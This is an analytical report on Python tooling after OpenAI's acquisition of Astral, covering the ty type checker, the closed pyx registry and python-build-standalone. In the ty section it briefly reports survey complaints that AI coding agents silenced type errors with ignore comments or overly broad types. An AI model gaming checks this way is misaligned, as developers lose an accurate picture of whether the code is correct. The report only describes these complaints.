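Line 12 asks for `"minute"`, but the key is `"minutes"`. Python would notice only when it ran the function. ty finds the mistake beforehand:

1. Lines 4 to 6 define a `Swimmer` as a dictionary with two keys, `name` for text and `minutes` for a number.
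2. Line 9 says that `entries` is a list of these dictionaries.
3. Line 11 puts them in a new list with Mia's dictionary, which has no annotation. ty infers from the rest of the list that Mia's dictionary should be a `Swimmer` too.
4. `sorted` passes each item in the list to the small function on line 12, so `entry` must be a `Swimmer`.
5. A `Swimmer` has no key called `"minute"`. ty reports an error and suggests `"minutes"`.

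A checker that treats Mia's dictionary as an ordinary dictionary no longer has a list of permitted keys, so it may miss the misspelling or reject the function even after the programmer corrects it. According to Marsh, ty was the only one of eight checkers that both reported the wrong key in the original example and accepted the corrected version. Astral chose the example, though, so the result doesn't show how often ty does better than the others.

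### Code without annotations

Many projects have annotations in some files and none in others. Python allows this mixture, which programmers call gradual typing. When a checker can't tell a value's type, it can treat the value as `Any` and accept any use of it.

Checkers differ in how soon they give up and use `Any`. Dickey (2026), in *How we chose Positron's Python type checker*, compared ty with three rivals for Positron, a code editor for data scientists. They were Meta's Pyrefly; Basedpyright, a fork of Microsoft's Pyright; and Zuban, by the programmer David Halter. One test had two lines:

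```
my_list = [1, 2, 3]
my_list.append("foo")
```

The three rivals inferred that the list should hold only numbers and reported the second line as an error. ty accepted it because the list had no type annotation. Astral's developers followed the gradual guarantee, the principle that removing an annotation from correct code should never cause an error. This spares people who work on old or exploratory code many false alarms, but it also lets some real mistakes through, for example if a later line adds up the list.

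ty has since become less permissive about functions. A test in エンジニアノート's *【Python】ty vs Pyrefly 実測比較* (2026), on a Japanese programming blog, used a function that returned a number and the same number as text, with no annotation for the result. The program then tried to add 1 to the text. Pyrefly inferred the result from the function's code and reported the error. ty, in a version from 18 November, treated the result as unknown and found the error only after the tester changed a setting.

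ty 1.0, released less than two weeks later, infers such results by default, according to *ty 1.0 est disponible* (francoistonic, 2026). Older comparisons therefore understate how many mistakes ty finds in unannotated code. The new default will probably also raise more false alarms there.

### Types as sets of values

Astral describes ty's approach as set-theoretic, which means ty treats a type as a set of values. `int` is the set of whole numbers, and `str` is the set of all pieces of text. The union `int | str` contains everything in either set, while an intersection, written with `&`, contains only the values in both. A `~` before a type means everything outside that set.

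The Japanese blog has a short example, shown here with different names:

```
def next_number(item: int | str | bool) -> int:
    if isinstance(item, bool):
        return 0
    return item + 1
```

Python counts `True` and `False`, the two values of type `bool`, as whole numbers. The function returns early for both, so on the last line `item` must be some other whole number, or text. ty writes this as `(int & ~bool) | str` and reports an error, because Python can't add 1 to text. Pyrefly reported the same error and named `str` as the problem, so ty's more exact description made no practical difference here.

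It matters more in another of Astral's examples, where a program combines two tests. One requires a batch of numbers to have at least three items, so its input must have a length. The other requires every number to be positive, so its input must supply whole numbers. ty infers that the combined test needs both, or `Sized & Iterable[int]`. It accepts a list and rejects an iterator, which supplies numbers one at a time and has no length. mypy rejected both the list and the iterator, and Pyright rejected combining the tests.

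Programmers can't yet rely on intersections in their own annotations, because Python's typing standard doesn't include them. In May 2026, Jelle Zijlstra, a member of the council that looks after the standard, proposed adding them, according to bernat.tech's *PyCon US 2026 Typing Summit Recap*.

Astral's Douglas Creager spoke at the same meeting and showed a nine-line program on which ty and four other checkers all failed. The program used a function that picks one of two values at random, supplying the first value, `None`, and leaving the second for later. When it supplied the number 2, a checker would report an error because 2 is not `None`, although Python runs the code without trouble. The checker had inferred too early that both values must have the same type as the first. Creager's solution was to keep every condition on the types until the program has supplied both values. Astral was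 already moving ty to this method, which probably led to the new solver in version 1.0 that Marsh describes.

### Checking again after an edit

ty is also a language server, a program that runs in the background of a code editor to show errors and suggest how to finish a line. The editor needs a new answer after nearly every change, and checking the whole project each time would be slow.

ty therefore saves the results of its earlier steps and records which ones depend on which. Suppose a shop's website has 500 files, and 20 of them use a function that converts prices. If a programmer changes how the function calculates a price but it still takes and returns a number, ty can keep its results for the other files. If the function now returns text, ty has to look again at the code that uses it. Programmers call this incremental checking.

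In one of Astral's measurements from the December 2025 beta release, ty took 4.7 milliseconds to update its list of errors after an edit to an important file in PyTorch, while Pyright took 386 milliseconds and Pyrefly took 2.38 seconds (quoted in Willison, 2025, *ty*). In Astral's editor tests for version 1.0, ty was the fastest on 14 of 17 projects.

These savings require ty to keep running between edits. A coding agent that runs `ty check` as a separate command starts a full check each time. Astral plans to use incremental checking outside editors too, which would help agents in particular.

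Saved results also take up memory. ty manages them with a Rust library called Salsa. Meta's team decided not to use Salsa for Pyrefly because they wanted more control over when memory is freed. Pyrefly's April 2026 *Python Type Checker Comparison* of speed and memory found that Pyrefly used less memory than ty on 31 of 53 packages, with a wider gap on larger projects.

### Astral's figures for ty 1.0

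Astral released ty 1.0 on 1 December 2026 and recommended it to all users for production work. In Astral's own tests of full checks, ty was the fastest on 16 of 18 open-source projects. On average it was 1.46 times as fast as Pyrefly and 3.56 times as fast as Zuban. Pyrefly was faster on PyTorch.

Astral also ran the conformance suite, about 140 test files that belong to Python's typing standard. Each file marks the lines where a checker should report an error. In one test, a dictionary describing a film may have extra entries as long as their values are true or false. Rejecting an extra entry marking the film as based on a novel is a false positive, and accepting one whose value is the number 1984 is a false negative.

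Astral counted 14 false positives and 13 false negatives for ty, against 190 and 109 for mypy. But mypy scores well below the best type checkers on this test. In Pyrefly's *Python Type Checker Comparison*, mypy fully passed 58% of the conformance test files in early March, while Pyright passed 98% and Zuban 96%. ty was last, with 53%. It has probably caught up with the best checkers since then, but Astral's comparison with mypy doesn't show that it has overtaken them.

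The suite also barely measures how a checker handles code without annotations, because the standard leaves much of that to each tool's developers. Pyrefly's team points out that some tests cover rare cases that most programmers will never encounter.

Still, the improvement is good evidence that Astral kept working on ty after the sale. ty had a combined 629 errors of both kinds in the suite at the Beta release, 370 in early March, two weeks before the announcement, and 27 in December. More than half of the reduction came after the early March count. The suite's tests change over time, so the counts are not exactly comparable, but those changes are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

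Astral's download figures come from PyPI's public records:

| Checker | October 2025 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| mypy | 55.2 million | 198.7 million | 3.6 times |
| Pyright | 14.4 million | 50.2 million | 3.5 times |
| ty | 1.7 million | 49.6 million | 29 times |
| Pyrefly | 394,000 | 10.1 million | 26 times |
| Zuban | 14,000 | 258,000 | 19 times |

Automated test machines inflate all of these download counts, including mypy's, but ty still rose from about 3% of mypy's downloads to 25%. Pyrefly grew almost as fast from a smaller base. The table understates Pyright's use because many people get it through Pylance, an extension for Microsoft's VS Code editor, rather than from PyPI.

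In November Astral also examined the 25,000 most-downloaded packages on PyPI. Of the repositories that had a type checker, 11.6% used ty, which put it third behind mypy and Pyright. Among those less than a year old, 22.6% used ty, 26.0% Pyright and 62.9% mypy. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some projects use several checkers.

InfoQ (2026) reported on a 2025 survey in which 58% of respondents used mypy and over 20% used at least one of the new Rust checkers, such as ty, Pyrefly and Zuban.

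### Comparisons from outside Astral

Independent tests support the claim that ty is much faster than the older checkers. Aleinikov (2026), in *ty 1.0 vs. Pyrefly vs. Zuban vs. Pyright vs. mypy*, timed the checkers on 17,999 lines of annotated code the day after the release. ty took 0.042 seconds, mypy 1.015 (24 times as long) and Pyright 3.148 (75 times as long). However, a programmer running one check by hand would hardly notice the second saved over mypy.

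The contest with Pyrefly is closer. In the Japanese blog's test on 3,000 generated files, ty took 1.04 seconds for its first run and Pyrefly 1.26. Later runs took 0.24 and 0.36 seconds. The Pyrefly team's own test in April had mixed results, some of which appear below in seconds:

| Project | ty | Pyrefly | mypy | Pyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pandas | 1.5 | 1.9 | 13.9 | 144.4 |
| SymPy | 1.6 | 4.0 | 15.5 | 79.9 |
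| NumPy | 30.6 | 4.8 | 8.0 | 70.9 |
| OpenAI's Python package | 4.6 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| Home Assistant | 2.2 | 2.2 | crashed | 51.3 |

Pyrefly's team thought a bug had probably caused ty's slow result on NumPy. Three weeks after the sale announcement, ty also took about 15 times as long as Meta's Pyrefly to check OpenAI's own public package. Both tools have changed a lot since. In Astral's earlier test for the Beta release, ty checked Home Assistant more than twice as fast as Pyrefly, so even the ranking depends on when someone runs the test and on which computer.

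Dickey chose Pyrefly, mainly for its clearer help texts and because it found real bugs in unannotated code. ty started fastest in the editor, in 2.2 seconds against 5.8 for Pyrefly, and suggested a first completion in 88 milliseconds against 190, but Dickey considered these differences negligible in daily use. Dickey made the choice in November 2025 and updated the measurements in March.

The checkers also find different mistakes. In *ty and pyrefly find different bugs*, Hopper (2026) compared ty and Pyrefly on Rich, a package for formatting text in a terminal. Hopper corrected the post two days later because one of the bugs credited to ty was a false alarm. A long list of errors therefore doesn't prove that a checker is good, and someone has to read the errors to see which are real.

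mypy keeps one advantage in its plugins, which teach it about packages that create code while a program runs. Aleinikov would keep mypy where a project depends on such a plugin. ty 1.0 reduces the need for some of them with built-in support for Django, Pydantic (a package for validating data), pytest and attrs.

### ty inside OpenAI

ty is now the default type checker at OpenAI and the most widely used one there, covering "many millions of lines of critical Python", according to Marsh. Moving to ty made checks 24 times as fast and cut peak memory use by 73%, both medians. A check that used to take two minutes and 10 gigabytes of memory would now take five seconds and 2.7 gigabytes. Marsh gives these figures without naming the checker that ty replaced, and nobody outside the company can verify them. They are plausible, because Aleinikov found a similar gap between ty and mypy.

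OpenAI therefore has a practical reason to keep paying for ty. If it stopped, it would save on Astral's salaries, but its programmers would eventually have to move all that code to another checker and deal with thousands of new error messages, because each tool infers types differently. OpenAI might also end up relying on a checker from Meta, a direct competitor in AI.

OpenAI also wants Codex to check its own work, and there is some evidence that type checkers help agents. Conner Nilsen of Meta's Pyrefly team tested two AI models on coding tasks with and without Pyrefly, according to bernat.tech. On Meta's own well-annotated code, Pyrefly raised the success rate from 79.6% to 83.9%, and the agents needed 21% fewer steps. On public projects with few annotations, it made no real difference, partly because the agents spent time on errors unrelated to the task.

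The agents benefited only when the team's software ran the checker after every edit and sent them the errors as a new message, not when they were just told they could run it. This is a reason for OpenAI to build ty into Codex, although Willison had doubted that doing so would work much better than instructions. The evidence is limited because Meta tested its own checker rather than ty, and the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Codex, are now out of date.

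*Python Typing Survey 2026* (Wiltz, 2026) found that 24.4% of 1,517 respondents had an AI coding tool run their type checker. Some complained that agents hid errors by adding comments that told the checker to ignore them, or by labelling everything with a type so broad that the checker could not detect mistakes.

Like most other users, OpenAI wants a fast checker with few false alarms, but it could differ from them over what to improve next. In the same survey, 65.1% of respondents to one question had trouble with missing type information in other people's packages. Meta's team has helped write such information for pandas and NumPy. OpenAI may see little reason to pay for similar work on packages that its programmers rarely use. ty's developers would probably fix a slow check that delayed hundreds of OpenAI's engineers before they fixed a problem that affected a few university laboratories.

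In March, Dickey thought it was unclear how the purchase would affect ty's priorities. So far, users outside OpenAI have benefited from the purchase. Built-in support for Django helps a large group of web developers, whether or not OpenAI uses Django. ty's releases have also become more frequent. Dickey counted 29 between November 2025 and the end of March, or one every five days. Between early April and 18 November, the version number rose from 0.0.29 to 0.0.107, which is one release every three days if Astral skipped no numbers.

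Meta uses Pyrefly on Instagram's 20 million lines of code, and in October Google (2026) announced that it had adopted Pyrefly as its Python type checker. Ty and Pyrefly, the two fastest-growing checkers, thus each have at least one very large company that needs them every day. Competition between them should protect users, since a team unhappy with ty could switch to Pyrefly, which is also free and similarly fast.

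### Running ty through uv

A type checker needs access to the packages a program uses. If ty uses the wrong environment, it may report that pandas is missing or check the code against the wrong version of it. On 13 October, Astral announced an experimental link between uv and ty to address this problem. The new command `uv check` prepares the project's environment, installs its packages and then runs ty.

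`uv check` uses the version of ty in the project's lockfile, so a new release of ty can't cause unexpected errors the way Ruff's new default rules did in July.

The link also covers single-file scripts, which can list their own requirements in comments at the top:

```
# /// script
# requires-python = ">=3.12"
# dependencies = ["pandas"]
# ///
```

This format is a Python standard, and uv could already use it to run a script. When the link is switched on, ty has uv create a separate environment for each script and checks the code against the packages there. Two scripts in the same folder can then use different versions of pandas without causing false errors.

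Users have to turn on this automatic setup themselves, because installing a package can run code from it. Otherwise, a programmer who opened a stranger's script in an editor might run that code by accident. The link was still a preview feature when ty 1.0 came out.

The current design fits Sklenka's statement that each of Astral's tools should be "individually usable". ty works without uv, and uv downloads ty only when someone first runs `uv check`. The integration between the two tools gets its information from another uv command, `uv workspace metadata`, whose output other companies' type checkers could presumably use too.

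But `uv check` runs only ty. Astral plans to add Ruff but has not mentioned mypy or Pyrefly. It is also working on checks that need both ty and Ruff, such as finding packages that a project lists but never uses. A team that relies on these checks would have to replace several functions at once if it stopped using Astral's tools.

For now, a team can stop using `uv check` fairly easily. Two commands replace it, one to install the packages and one to run a checker. The team's type annotations follow a shared standard, so they remain useful with any other tool. Switching takes work because checkers interpret some code differently. Python Developer Tooling Handbook gives the example of a list that starts empty and then receives a number. mypy infers that the list holds whole numbers, while ty and Pyright accept anything in it, so changing checkers can reveal new errors or hide old ones. A team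 that wants to keep the option of switching could occasionally run a second checker. Among respondents to this year's typing survey who named their checkers, half used more than one.

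## pyx: the paid package registry

uv, Ruff and ty are free, so Astral needed something else to sell. In August 2025 it announced pyx, a package registry for companies, whose name people pronounce letter by letter, according to Gooding (2025), in *Astral Launches pyx*. Less than ten months later, after joining OpenAI, Marsh said his team would shut down the hosted service.

### What a private registry does

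A package registry is a site from which installers such as uv and pip download packages. PyPI is open to everyone, while a private registry serves one organisation and requires a login.

Suppose a hotel chain's programmers have written a package called `room-prices`, which both the website and the phone app use. They can't put it on PyPI because anyone could download it. They could copy the files into each project, but then they would have to make every correction in each copy. With a private registry, they publish a new version once, and each project installs it with the usual command.

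Most registries also handle public packages. For example, tox-dev's *peryx*, a free registry that a company can run itself, stores copies of PyPI packages alongside the company's own and offers both at a single address. If PyPI is down, programmers can still install any package the registry has already copied.

The single address also prevents a known kind of attack. Someone who learns the name `room-prices` could upload a malicious package with that name to PyPI and call it version 99. If the chain has told pip to look at both PyPI and a private site, pip normally installs the higher version, regardless of which site it comes from. In peryx, a company's own packages override public ones, so the attacker's version never reaches the programmers.

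Companies also want control over which public packages their staff install. In its notes on an interview about pyx, Talk Python To Me compares the registry to an organisation's front door. With pyx, a company could filter packages by age, popularity or known security holes. The hotel chain might block any release less than a week old in case it is malicious. pip can ignore very new packages too, but a rule in the registry covers every laptop and test machine that uses the registry.

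A company could get much of this from free software such as peryx, but it would need someone to run the server, back it up and fix it when it fails. Many companies would rather pay for a service that does this.

### What pyx added

Astral called pyx "an optimized backend for uv". A backend is the part of a system that runs on a server. Astral could design pyx and uv to suit each other. It claimed on its product page, *PYX*, that pyx was ten times as fast as other private registries, but gave no measurements.

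Users of uv raised many of the problems that pyx addressed. Some asked why everyone on their team had to build the same packages again and again. uv can't solve this alone, because each copy runs on one computer, separately from the others. A server can build the package once and give everybody the finished wheel. Other users found it hard to log in to their company's registry, or had builds fail after a new release of setuptools, a tool for building packages.

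The most ambitious part of pyx concerned graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning. Programs use Nvidia's GPUs through software called CUDA, which has many versions. FlashAttention, a package that speeds up a central calculation in language models, has to match the user's versions of CUDA, PyTorch and Python. A wheel's file name identifies the Python version, operating system and type of main processor, but has no standard place for the CUDA or PyTorch version. So users have to find the right wheel themselves or build the package from source, which can take hours on an ordinary computer.

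A package that supports nine versions of PyTorch, five versions of Python and two CPU architectures needs 90 wheels for each version of CUDA. Astral built such wheels in advance, and pyx offered the ones that suited the customer's hardware. Marsh told Talk Python that companies would pay for this because machine-learning researchers are expensive and few people have the knowledge of both GPUs and Python packaging that the work requires.

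Astral planned to go further, with a registry that could analyze the types in a company's code and in its dependencies. Such a registry could, for example, warn the hotel chain before it upgraded a package that the new version had removed a function its website calls. Astral does not appear to have released anything like this.

pyx's first customers were Ramp, which makes software for company spending; Intercom, which makes customer-service software; and fal, which runs AI models for other businesses. Developers could use uv with other registries and pyx with other installers.

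### How Marsh planned to make money

Marsh had described the plan almost a year before pyx appeared. In a September 2024 statement quoted in *pyx* (Willison, 2025), he wrote, "I don't want to charge people money to use our tools". He also didn't want Astral's free products to compete with its paid ones, which he saw as a common problem among companies that sell a hosted version of their open-source program. Such a company loses a sale whenever somebody runs the free version successfully, so it has a reason to hold back features or make the program awkward to install.

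Marsh instead wanted to sell companies replacements for things they already paid for, such as a private registry. Every company that adopted uv would be a possible customer. If Astral made uv worse or began to charge for it, fewer companies would use it and fewer would hear about pyx. Marsh later said that many of pyx's customers had come to Astral through the free tools. Willison thought the plan was sensible and consistent with Marsh's earlier promises.

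Under the plan, Astral could still have added features to uv that worked only with pyx. That would have put companies using another registry at a disadvantage, even though uv remained free.

GPU packages were a harder case, because a free solution would have weakened one of the main reasons to buy pyx. Astral was still helping to design an open standard that would let installers detect the user's GPU and choose the right wheel, and it released an experimental version of uv that did this for PyTorch. Astral worked on the free solution while selling a paid one, which suggests good intentions, but it might have acted differently if investors had pressed harder for revenue.

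When Astral announced pyx, it wrote that its tools would stay free, open source and permissively licensed "forever". That commitment was firmer than anything in the March 2026 announcements, but it was part of a strategy to support the tools with paid services.

pyx did bring in money. According to Marsh, Astral had "real revenue" that grew well, from a small number of customers, though he gave no figures. About a quarter of the team worked on the commercial side, including Marsh. With about 16 developers in all, that would be about four people.

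At $160,000 each, those 16 developers would have cost about $2.6 million a year. If a typical customer had paid $50,000 a year, an invented figure, Astral would have needed more than 50 customers just to cover those salaries. "A small number" suggests it had far fewer, so investors were probably still paying for most of the work on uv when OpenAI made its offer.

### The end of the hosted service

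Neither announcement in March mentioned pyx, so people had to guess what would happen to it. SiliconANGLE (2026) said it might give OpenAI a new source of revenue. Willison doubted that it made sense within OpenAI, and the hosts of the podcast Python Bytes thought the sale probably meant the end of pyx.

Marsh confirmed the closure in his Talk Python interview, recorded on 2 June and published on 17 June. "We're going to wind down like the hosted service there", he said. He did not give a closing date or say what would happen to customers' contracts and data.

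Astral doesn't seem to have published a formal notice of the closure. Cloudsmith's *pyx Registry Alternative for uv & Python* says that Astral "announced" it, which may refer to the interview. Cloudsmith sells a competing registry and wants pyx's customers. Its page, last updated on 1 September, describes pyx as still being phased out, so it is unclear whether the service was still running then. On a 2026 version of its product page, Astral still invites companies to get in touch and doesn't mention a closure, but that version may predate the decision.

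The lack of a public notice is less strange for pyx than it would be for uv, because pyx was not open to everyone at launch and Astral could have emailed its few customers directly. Outsiders cannot tell whether those customers received generous terms or very little time.

Moving to another registry is probably not very hard. In Cloudsmith's instructions, a customer creates a new repository connected to PyPI, uploads its private packages and changes the registry address that its programmers and test machines use. Cloudsmith benefits from making this sound easy, but its registry follows the same standard as PyPI, so uv and pip can use it without changes. Customers would also have to update their uv lockfiles, which record where each package came from, and set up their security rules again.

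OpenAI's promise covered Astral's open-source products and little else, so the closure did not break it. Pierre's paying customers got a clearer assurance in November.

In the March discussion of ibraheemdev's post, hijodelsol, who distrusted OpenAI's finances, advised serious users against adopting ty and pyx. That advice now looks half right. Companies that followed it avoided having to move from pyx to another registry, but ty has since reached version 1.0, and OpenAI's finances may have had nothing to do with the end of pyx.

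### GPU packages for everyone

In the same interview, Marsh said that Astral would publish its work on GPU packages and let anyone download the wheels. Astral has since opened a free site called the Astral GPU indexes, which works with uv and pip. The site has a list of packages for each of eight versions of CUDA, and another for computers without a GPU. The longest list, for CUDA 12.8, has 22 packages, and the shortest, for CUDA 11.8, has one.

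Each wheel's version number shows what it fits. An example is:

```
flash-attn==2.8.3.post1+cu.12.6.torch.2.12
```

This is release 2.8.3.post1 of FlashAttention, built for CUDA 12.6 and PyTorch 2.12. The user has to know the CUDA and PyTorch versions and pick the matching list, whereas pyx offered builds based on the customer's hardware. If Python's developers adopt the open standard that Astral is helping to write, installers could choose the right build for everyone.

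Astral has kept the site up to date for at least some packages. One copy of the site offered that release of FlashAttention for PyTorch versions up to 2.12, and a later copy offered it for versions up to 2.14. But the CUDA 12.6 list for vLLM, a program that runs language models, stopped at a release from the summer of 2025.

Astral says the wheels come from "open source build pipelines", meaning the automated steps for making them are public. If Astral stopped, another group could in principle continue, but it would have to pay for the computers that build and store the wheels.

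The GPU work was the only part of pyx that Marsh promised to publish. Astral doesn't appear to have released the rest, including the code that hosted companies' private packages and applied their security rules.

### Who pays for the tools now

OpenAI now pays Astral's developers, and the tools earn nothing. The tools never covered their costs before the acquisition either, and investors funded the company. pyx was supposed to bring in enough money to cover those costs. In *OpenAI to acquire Astral, creators of Ruff, uv, and ty*, a thread on the discussion site Tildes, one user called their earlier hope that services like pyx would earn enough to spare Astral a sale naive.

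A few million dollars a year is a small expense for OpenAI, even if it pays Astral's developers far more than $160,000 each. But OpenAI could cut that expense without losing any sales. An independent Astral would have risked losing pyx customers if it neglected uv. A company such as Ramp could have threatened to cancel its contract if uv got worse, but now it can only complain or switch to another tool. OpenAI's own use of the tools is now its main financial reason to maintain them.

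Marsh takes the opposite view. He told Talk Python that Astral was under growing pressure to make money and had to choose projects that fitted its commercial plans. The GPU wheels are the best evidence that users gain when this pressure is gone. They were a selling point of pyx, and now students and university laboratories that would never have paid for it can use them for free.

The free tools may also have gained developers, because Astral moved the four people who had worked on pyx to other projects. If all four had joined the open-source tools, the number of developers on those tools would have risen from 12 to 16. The real increase is probably smaller, since the team has also started experiments, possibly including tools for Rust programmers.

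Marsh said in June that the team had written a charter and was setting goals two months at a time. Most of the goals then concerned the open-source tools, including some problems that "probably don't matter that much to OpenAI" but matter a lot to other users. This is reassuring about the summer of 2026, but two-month goals don't commit anyone to continuing that work the following year.

Astral also used pyx to test ty. Before ty's beta release, pyx made up most of the Python code the team tested it on, but the team now uses OpenAI's much larger codebase. If OpenAI cut the team's budget, Astral's developers could not easily return to their old plan. They would need new investors and a new product, and would have to win back customers who had moved to other registries.

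## python-build-standalone: the Python builds that uv installs

uv can install Python itself as well as packages. It gets Python from python-build-standalone, an Astral project that publishes ready-made copies of the interpreter. A user can unpack one in any folder and run it from there. Other tools download the same files, so some programmers depend on Astral's builds without ever using uv.

### Why an ordinary build is hard to move

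The Python interpreter is largely C code, which has to be compiled into instructions for a particular kind of processor. On Linux and macOS, an ordinary build often works properly only on the computer that produced it.

One reason is that the build process writes fixed paths into the finished program. If Ana builds Python in `/home/ana/python` and copies the folder to a colleague's computer, Python may still look for some of its files in `/home/ana/python`, which doesn't exist there.

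Python also relies on operating system libraries. For example, its `sqlite3` module, which handles small databases, normally loads a file called `libsqlite3.so`. If the colleague's computer doesn't have that file, `import sqlite3` fails.

Python's developers therefore publish mainly source code and leave others to compile it for each system, according to Larson (2026), in *macOS and Python (Python Language Summit 2026)*. The official site, python.org, has installers for Windows and macOS, and Linux distributions supply their own builds, so Astral (2024) overstated its case in claiming that only python-build-standalone offered a ready-to-use Python to download. But the macOS installer can put Python in only one place on the system, and a Linux distribution may not have the version a project needs.

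Programmers who needed another version often used pyenv, which compiles Python on their own computer. This takes much longer than a download and can fail if a compiler or library is missing. By default, pyenv also skips optimisations that would make Python run faster.

### How Astral makes Python portable

Astral patches Python's build system to use relative paths, so the finished program looks for its files in folders near its own, wherever the user has put it.

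Astral also copies most of the libraries into Python itself, a technique called static linking. For example, the `sqlite3` module in these builds contains SQLite's code, so it doesn't need `libsqlite3.so`.

Astral uses Debian Jessie, a version of Linux from 2015, to make the Linux builds for ordinary Intel and AMD processors, according to the project's *Technical Notes* (2026). A program compiled on an old Linux system usually runs on newer ones, but a program compiled on a new system often fails on older ones. Astral also limits which processor instructions the builds may use, so that they work on older machines (python-build-standalone's *Python Standalone Builds*).

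Licences affect the choice of libraries. Python can use the readline library to let people edit what they type at its prompt, but readline is licensed under the GPL, whose conditions could extend to anyone who distributes a Python build containing it. Since 2023, the Linux builds have instead used libedit, which has a more permissive licence. Astral keeps one database module in a separate file so that companies that object to the module's licence can delete it.

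In late 2024, each release had 947 files for different Python versions, operating systems, processors and build options. Python's build process changes every year, and Astral has to revise its patches to match.

### When a computer lacks the right version

Suppose a laptop has Python 3.11 and its owner copies a project that needs Python 3.14. When the owner types `uv run report.py`, uv finds no suitable Python on the laptop. It downloads the 3.14 build for the laptop's operating system and processor, unpacks it in a separate folder and uses it for the project's virtual environment. Python 3.11 stays in place, and programs that use it still work.

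Someone who only wants to try a version of Python can run `uvx --managed-python python@3.14`. The `--managed-python` option makes uv use a "managed" Python, meaning one that uv downloaded itself, even if the computer already has a suitable one (python-build-standalone's *Running Distributions*).

### From one volunteer to Astral

Gregory Szorc began the project to support PyOxidizer, a tool for turning a Python program into a single executable file. The project's GitHub page dates from December 2018, according to ecosyste.ms. Other tools then adopted the builds, including Rye and later uv. In the forum discussion of *PEP 711*, a 2023 proposal about ready-made Python builds, a participant said that companies were also starting to rely on the project's builds and did not want to depend so heavily on one volunteer.

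Szorc cut back on open-source work in March 2024 and asked Marsh for help. Astral's staff made every release from April onwards, automated the publishing process and added support for Python 3.13. The project formally moved to Astral on 17 December 2024. Szorc (2024) wrote in *Transferring Python Build Standalone Stewardship to Astral* that it was already "effectively an Astral maintained project" by then. He kept access to the code and hoped to remain an occasional adviser.

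By then the builds had been downloaded more than 70 million times. Over 50 million of those downloads, about 70%, had come since March 2024, soon after uv's first release. Automated test machines probably account for many of them.

Besides uv and Rye, Astral listed four tools that installed these builds: the Python tools pipx and Hatch; mise, which installs many programming languages; and rules_python, which adds Python support to Bazel, a system for building large projects. Szorc's own list also included Rye and rules_python. So a team that left uv for Hatch because it distrusted OpenAI could still end up running a Python that Astral had built.

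### Why the builds worried some maintainers

In the *OpenAI to acquire Astral* thread, one participant wondered "most of all" what would happen to python-build-standalone, because several other tools had seemed ready to adopt it. Another thought it would be "a real problem" for a single company to own such an important set of builds, particularly a company with OpenAI's reputation.

Anyone may fork uv's code, which offered some reassurance to people who worried about uv. The build scripts are open source too, under the Mozilla Public License 2.0, which requires anyone who distributes changed versions of the project's files to share those changes. But most users need finished copies of Python. To provide them, someone has to run the scripts for every system, test the results and publish them, then do it again whenever Python or one of the included libraries needs a security fix.

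Static linking makes it more important for Astral to release updates quickly. Suppose a website runs on Linux, and somebody discovers a security hole in OpenSSL, the library that encrypts its connections. If the website uses the Python that came with Linux, an administrator can usually update the system's copy of OpenSSL and restart the website. Astral's Python contains its own copy, which that update doesn't change, so the website remains vulnerable until Astral releases a new build and the administrator installs it.

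Users also have to trust whoever made the build. A programmer can read uv's source code, but can't easily tell whether a compiled copy of Python contains something that its source code does not. Astral's Linux builds start from fixed snapshots of Debian, so outsiders can repeat the process under nearly the same conditions, though few users would do this.

So far Astral has kept the builds up to date. It made at least ten releases, about one a week, between 20 March, the day after the sale announcement, and 2 June. Two releases, on 23 and 24 March, failed to publish properly because Astral had trouble uploading files to its mirror, a second download site it had started using that month. The files on GitHub were correct, and a release on 25 March replaced both releases (NewReleases' *github astral-sh/python-build-standalone 20260325* (2026)).

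The builds can also have faults that are not in Python's source code. Some Linux builds were wrongly marked as needing an unsafe memory setting, so newer systems would not load Python's shared library. NewReleases' *github astral-sh/python-build-standalone 20260408* (2026) lists the fix among that day's changes. Only the builds' maintainers can fix a fault like this for everyone.

October was a harder test because Python's developers released three versions of Python 3.15 that month. The first came out on 9 October, and by the next day Nesbitt had reported that uv installed Python 3.15 by default. Astral also updated its builds within days of the eMudhra certificate failure.

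### Plans for official builds

Some of Python's developers want python.org to offer builds that run from any folder. In the March thread, the project's leader wrote that it had begun the previous October. In *The Python Community's Institutional Response to the Astral Acquisition Has Begun*, Green identifies the writer as Brett Cannon, a longtime core developer of Python. Green presents the project as a response to the sale, but it started about five months before the sale.

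Cannon had proposed it at a meeting of core developers in autumn 2025. The slides, *I want pre-built binaries for ...*, are on Cannon's notes website. They begin with extensions for Anthropic's Claude desktop app, then `uv run` and python-build-standalone, apparently to show how much software depended on the builds. If so, part of an Anthropic product now relies on builds that belong to OpenAI.

Cannon listed benefits including builds "as trusted as python.org" and less risk "if something were to happen to Astral". Official builds would be required for the systems Python supports most fully and optional for those it supports least. Astral and Linux distributions could still offer faster versions. When Cannon asked whether Python should have more ready-made builds, the answer was yes, if Cannon could get them to work and everyone agreed.

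An earlier forum discussion, *Creating a standalone CPython distribution*, shows one reason for hesitation. Whenever one participant suggested static linking, someone brought up OpenSSL, because Python's developers would then have to publish new builds each time a serious flaw was found in it. The participant replied that the developers probably had to do this for Windows already. The current plan avoids most of the problem by leaving more libraries outside the build. The builds would therefore depend more on each Linux system than Astral's do, and the developers have to decide which old systems to support.

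Another obstacle was that the standalone builds needed many complicated changes to Python, according to a participant in the forum thread *Publish Linux installer on*. The participant said the builds' author had tried and failed to get these patches accepted into the main project. Each accepted patch would make an official build easier to produce and leave Astral with less to maintain. In 2024 Astral made getting them accepted one of its goals for the project.

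Cannon confirmed in March that Astral had always supported this. Cannon had given all the patches a first review in late January and was waiting for Astral to submit them to the main project, but Astral's staff had been too busy. The delay began before the announcement, so OpenAI can't have caused all of it. Cannon intended to "push on regardless". It is unclear how many of the patches Astral has submitted since.

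In the same thread, Cannon mentioned a PEP (Python Enhancement Proposal, a formal proposal to change Python) that had to come first. This was probably PEP 832, which Cannon (2026) pointed readers to on 15 April in *FYI Virtual environment discovery PEP*. It covers how tools find a project's virtual environment and would not create any builds. The older proposal, *PEP 711*, would set a standard zip format for ready-made Python builds, but Python's developers do not appear to have adopted it.

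There has been little visible progress since. In spring 2026, the files in the project's planning repository on GitHub had not changed for about five months, according to ecosyste.ms' *Repository for discussing/planning prebuilt binaries of CPython*. That is weak evidence, because developers could have been working elsewhere, but none of the 15 talks from July's meeting of core developers has a title about relocatable builds (Python Software Foundation's *Python Language Summit 2026 blog posts are now available* (2026)). The release notes in *Python Release Python 3.15.0* describe changes to the official Windows and macOS builds but don't mention relocatable ones, and no trial builds seem to have appeared.

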